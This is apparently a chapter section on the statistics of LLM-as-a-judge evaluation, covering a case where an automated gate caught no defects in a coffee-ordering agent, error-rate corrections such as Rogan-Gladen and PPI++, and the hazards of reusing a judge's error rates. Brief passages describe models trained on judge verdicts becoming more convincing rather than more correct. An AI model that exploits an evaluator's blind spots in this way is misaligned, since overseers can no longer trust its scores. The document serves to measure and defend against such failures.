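### A judge that flagged nothing

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one language model, often called an LLM judge, to grade another's output. Most studies of these judges report how often they agree with people. When most output is good, a judge can have a high agreement rate and still miss much of the bad output, just as a reviewer who labels every file benign can have high accuracy when few files are malicious.

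In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) counted how many real problems a judge caught in a working product, an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations of five to nine customer turns. The judge scored each conversation for brand voice, personalisation and understanding of the customer's intent, and an automatic gate then passed or failed it. People separately read the full transcripts.

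Readers identified nine recurring problems in the first batch of 31 conversations, and the automatic system had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In the second batch, which extended the first to 100 conversations, readers confirmed 23 separate defects, and the gate did not fail any conversation. The "one in five" in the title is close to a running estimate of 18% over several batches, but that estimate mixes different ways of counting problems.

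Zhang and colleagues traced the zero mainly to the gate, which nobody had connected to the judge's scores, rather than to what the judge noticed. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In another set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220.

The scoring sheet caused a second loss. Of those 125 notes, 114 described mistakes in the customer's cart or order confirmation. The sheet had no category for either kind of mistake, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

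The gate therefore missed every defective conversation in the second batch, a miss rate of 1. The judge's own miss rate and false-flag rate are unknown, but its false-flag rate appears to be high. Two people independently read 80 conversations and between them found defects in about 15, or 19%. If the 220 conversations were similar, at least 38% of them had a bug note but no defect that those readers would have found, and the false-flag rate f would be at least about 0.47. Connecting the notes directly to the gate could then make it reject nearly half of the good conversations.

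The readers also missed defects. One flagged 15 of the 80 conversations and the other flagged nine, and most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed. A single reader's verdicts are therefore a weak gold label, and a single reader identified the 23 defects in the second batch.

The judge detected faults within one reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language, more reliably than faults that appear only across several turns, such as a drink in the cart that the customer never ordered. The generated conversations contained many situations of the second kind, so the overall miss rate may be lower on ordinary traffic.

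Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges recognised fewer than a quarter of bad outputs. Adding more judges may not solve this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 82 scientific papers with reviews by models from three companies. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, and two human reviewers in 3%. A panel of models therefore probably offers fewer independent opinions than its size suggests, although overlap in what reviewers notice does not prove that they miss the same things.

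### Correcting an observed rate

If someone has measured a judge's error rates, they can correct the share of answers that it flags. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening. Suppose a share b of the answers is wrong. The earlier formula for a malicious label, with b in place of η, then gives the share that the judge flags:

observed rate = f + (1 − m − f)b.

Subtracting f and dividing by 1 − m − f gives

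true rate = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the correction with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers (m = 0.30) and rejects 10% of right ones (f = 0.10). If 60% of a model's answers are wrong, this judge flags 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 46% of all its answers. Subtracting f and dividing by 1 − m − f recovers the true error rate, (0.46 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 60%.

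As with single scores, the raw rate is too low when the true rate is above f / (m + f), which is 25% here, and too high when it is below. The raw rate also understates changes. If developers cut the share of wrong answers from 60% to 30%, the raw rate falls only from 46% to 28%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Let p be the observed rate among n judged answers, and suppose the calibration set contains n₁ wrong and n₀ right answers. The standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

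When a person or a model judges language-model outputs, the share flagged as malicious can be corrected for the judge's errors. Suppose the judge flags a share p of n outputs, misses a share m of n₁ outputs known to be malicious, and wrongly flags a share f of n₀ outputs known to be benign. The corrected estimate of the malicious share is b = (p − f) / (1 − m − f). If the three samples are independent and m + f is less than 1, the estimate's approximate standard error is √[p(1 − p) / n + b²m(1 − m) / n₁ + (1 − b)²f(1 − f) / n₀] / (1 − m − f).

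With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 120 wrong and 80 right ones, the corrected rate in the example is 60% plus or minus 11 points. The uncorrected rate, 46% plus or minus 3 points, has a narrower interval that excludes the true rate. Judging unlimited answers would narrow the corrected interval only to plus or minus 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 calibration samples.

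### Where the correction breaks down

Dividing by 1 − m − f magnifies every error in the observed rate. The table shows the effect of an error of two percentage points for reviewers from this and earlier sections.

| Reviewer | 1 − m − f | Resulting error in the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (m = 0.20, f = 0.05) | 0.75 | 2.7 points |
| Judge with m = 0.30, f = 0.10 | 0.60 | 3.3 points |
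| Hotel reviews, fake if any of three students flags it | 0.21 | 10 points |
| Readers of AI-written product reviews | 0.02 | 100 points |

When m + f = 1, the observed rate equals f regardless of the true rate, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Errors in m and f cause similar problems near that point because they change a small denominator.

When a reviewer flags nothing, the observed rate is zero and the formula gives −f / (1 − m − f), which is zero or negative for any informative reviewer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the defects in their second batch, and that the absence of flags places no limit on the true rate without independent human data.

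Knowing the miss rate from another source would put an upper limit on the true rate of bad conversations. If a gate is known to catch 20% of bad conversations and flags none of 100 conversations, it probably flags fewer than 3% in the long run, so the true rate is probably below 15%. If it catches only 2%, the same calculation gives a limit of 150%, which rules nothing out. A gate that ignores the judge's scores is like the second case.

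Even when a gate flags some conversations, the share of all conversations that are bad remains uncertain over a wide range if the gate's false-positive rate, f, is unmeasured. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of the bad ones. Half of all conversations are bad if f is zero, and one third are if f is 0.05.

### Other ways to combine human and judge verdicts

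A team with 200 human verdicts could also ignore the judge and report the share of answers that people found wrong. In the example, this gives 60% plus or minus 6.8 points, a smaller margin of error than the Rogan-Gladen correction achieves even with unlimited judge verdicts.

Lee and colleagues calculate when that correction becomes worthwhile. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% before adding the judge can beat using human verdicts alone, and even then it helps only when the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a small model was good enough.

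*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same human verdicts differently. It takes the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average gap between human and judge on the calibration set. In the example, the judge flags 92 of the 200 calibration answers (46%) and people reject 120 (60%), so PPI adds 14 points to the judge's rate. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets:

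estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set).

The multiplier λ depends on how informative the judge is. It is zero for an uninformative judge, which leaves the human rate unchanged. The table gives the margin of error for each method in the example, with 200 human verdicts and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
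| Rogan-Gladen | 9.3 points |
| Human verdicts only | 6.8 points |
| PPI | 6.2 points |
| PPI++ | 5.5 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that no estimator improves on a well-tuned PPI++ when labels are binary. Maximum likelihood, which estimates b, m and f together from both data sets, reaches the same precision if its assumptions hold.

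Rogan-Gladen is less precise than the other methods because it uses the calibration set only to measure the judge's error rates. The others also use it as evidence of how common wrong answers are. That evidence is useful if the calibration set is a random sample of the answers under test, and misleading otherwise.

Suppose 30% of the calibration answers are wrong, but 60% of the answers under test are. On the calibration set the judge flags 28% and people reject 30%, so PPI adds two points to the judge's flag rate on the test answers and estimates 48%. PPI++ gives about 41%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 60%, because m and f have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the two sets had different base rates. A team that has measured its judge on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or on planted samples, therefore needs Rogan-Gladen or a fresh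 random sample.

When a calibration set has only 20 or 30 human verdicts, maximum likelihood can produce implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict m and f to ranges that the human verdicts support. This makes the estimates more stable but introduces some bias. It reduced the average squared error by up to 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike.

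A second version groups the answers by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few human verdicts. This grouping helps when the judge's confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong. But a wrong answer that the judge passes with high confidence falls into the same group as the plainly correct ones.

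### Using error rates measured on another model

Since Rogan-Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, m and f, a team might measure them once on one model's answers and reuse them for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when this is safe. The judge must have the same m and f on the new model's answers as on the first model's.

The change that Wen and colleagues measured can make a correction based on old error rates fail. Suppose a reviewer has m = 0.30 and f = 0.10 on a model's programs before training, and 65% of the programs are wrong. After training, 65% are still wrong and f is unchanged, but m has risen to 0.48, so the reviewer flags 37% of the programs instead of 49%. Correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 45% wrong. The model seems to have improved by 20 points, but its programs have only become more convincing.

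Fiedler found an equally large failure with real answers to multiple-choice questions in maths and biology. The table compares Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, using Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers mean Gemma 3 is more accurate.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
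| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, 1 − m − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using the same error rates for both models put the better one 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Using separate rates removed this false certainty, but the interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap.

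In maths the judge was more consistent, and the difference between its two values of 1 − m − f could have been due to chance. Even so, sharing the rates made a near tie look like a clear win for Qwen. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in 1 − m − f as necessary for sharing the rates, but not as proof that sharing them is safe.

Teams should also compare m and f separately, because their sum can stay the same while both change. If the old rates are m = 0.30 and f = 0.10, and the rates for the new model are m = 0.40 and f = 0, then 1 − m − f is 0.60 for both. But if 30% of the new model's answers are wrong, the judge flags 18%, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives an estimate of 13% wrong.

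Reusing a judge's error rates is most defensible when the judge, its instructions and the type of task are unchanged, and a human check of each model's output finds similar values for both rates. This check requires some of the labelling that reuse was meant to avoid. A new check is essential after a model is trained on the judge's verdicts, because that training rewards whatever the judge misses.

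### A corrected average leaves the labels unchanged

All these methods estimate how many answers are wrong, but none identifies which ones. In the example with m = 0.30 and f = 0.10, suppose the judge labels 1,000 answers, of which 600 are wrong.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Right answers | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

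The Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts the 460 flags to an estimated 600 wrong answers, but a developer who trains on the judge's labels still has 180 wrong answers marked as right. By Bayes' rule, each of the 540 passed answers has a one in three chance of being wrong. Because this probability is the same for every passed answer, it can't be used to identify the 180 wrong ones.

Correcting the loss during training, as Natarajan and colleagues do, can compensate for those labels if the misses are spread evenly over all wrong answers. But if the judge passes nearly every wrong answer of one convincing kind, the reward model learns to score that kind highly and RLHF then makes it more common, even if the estimate of 600 is exactly right.
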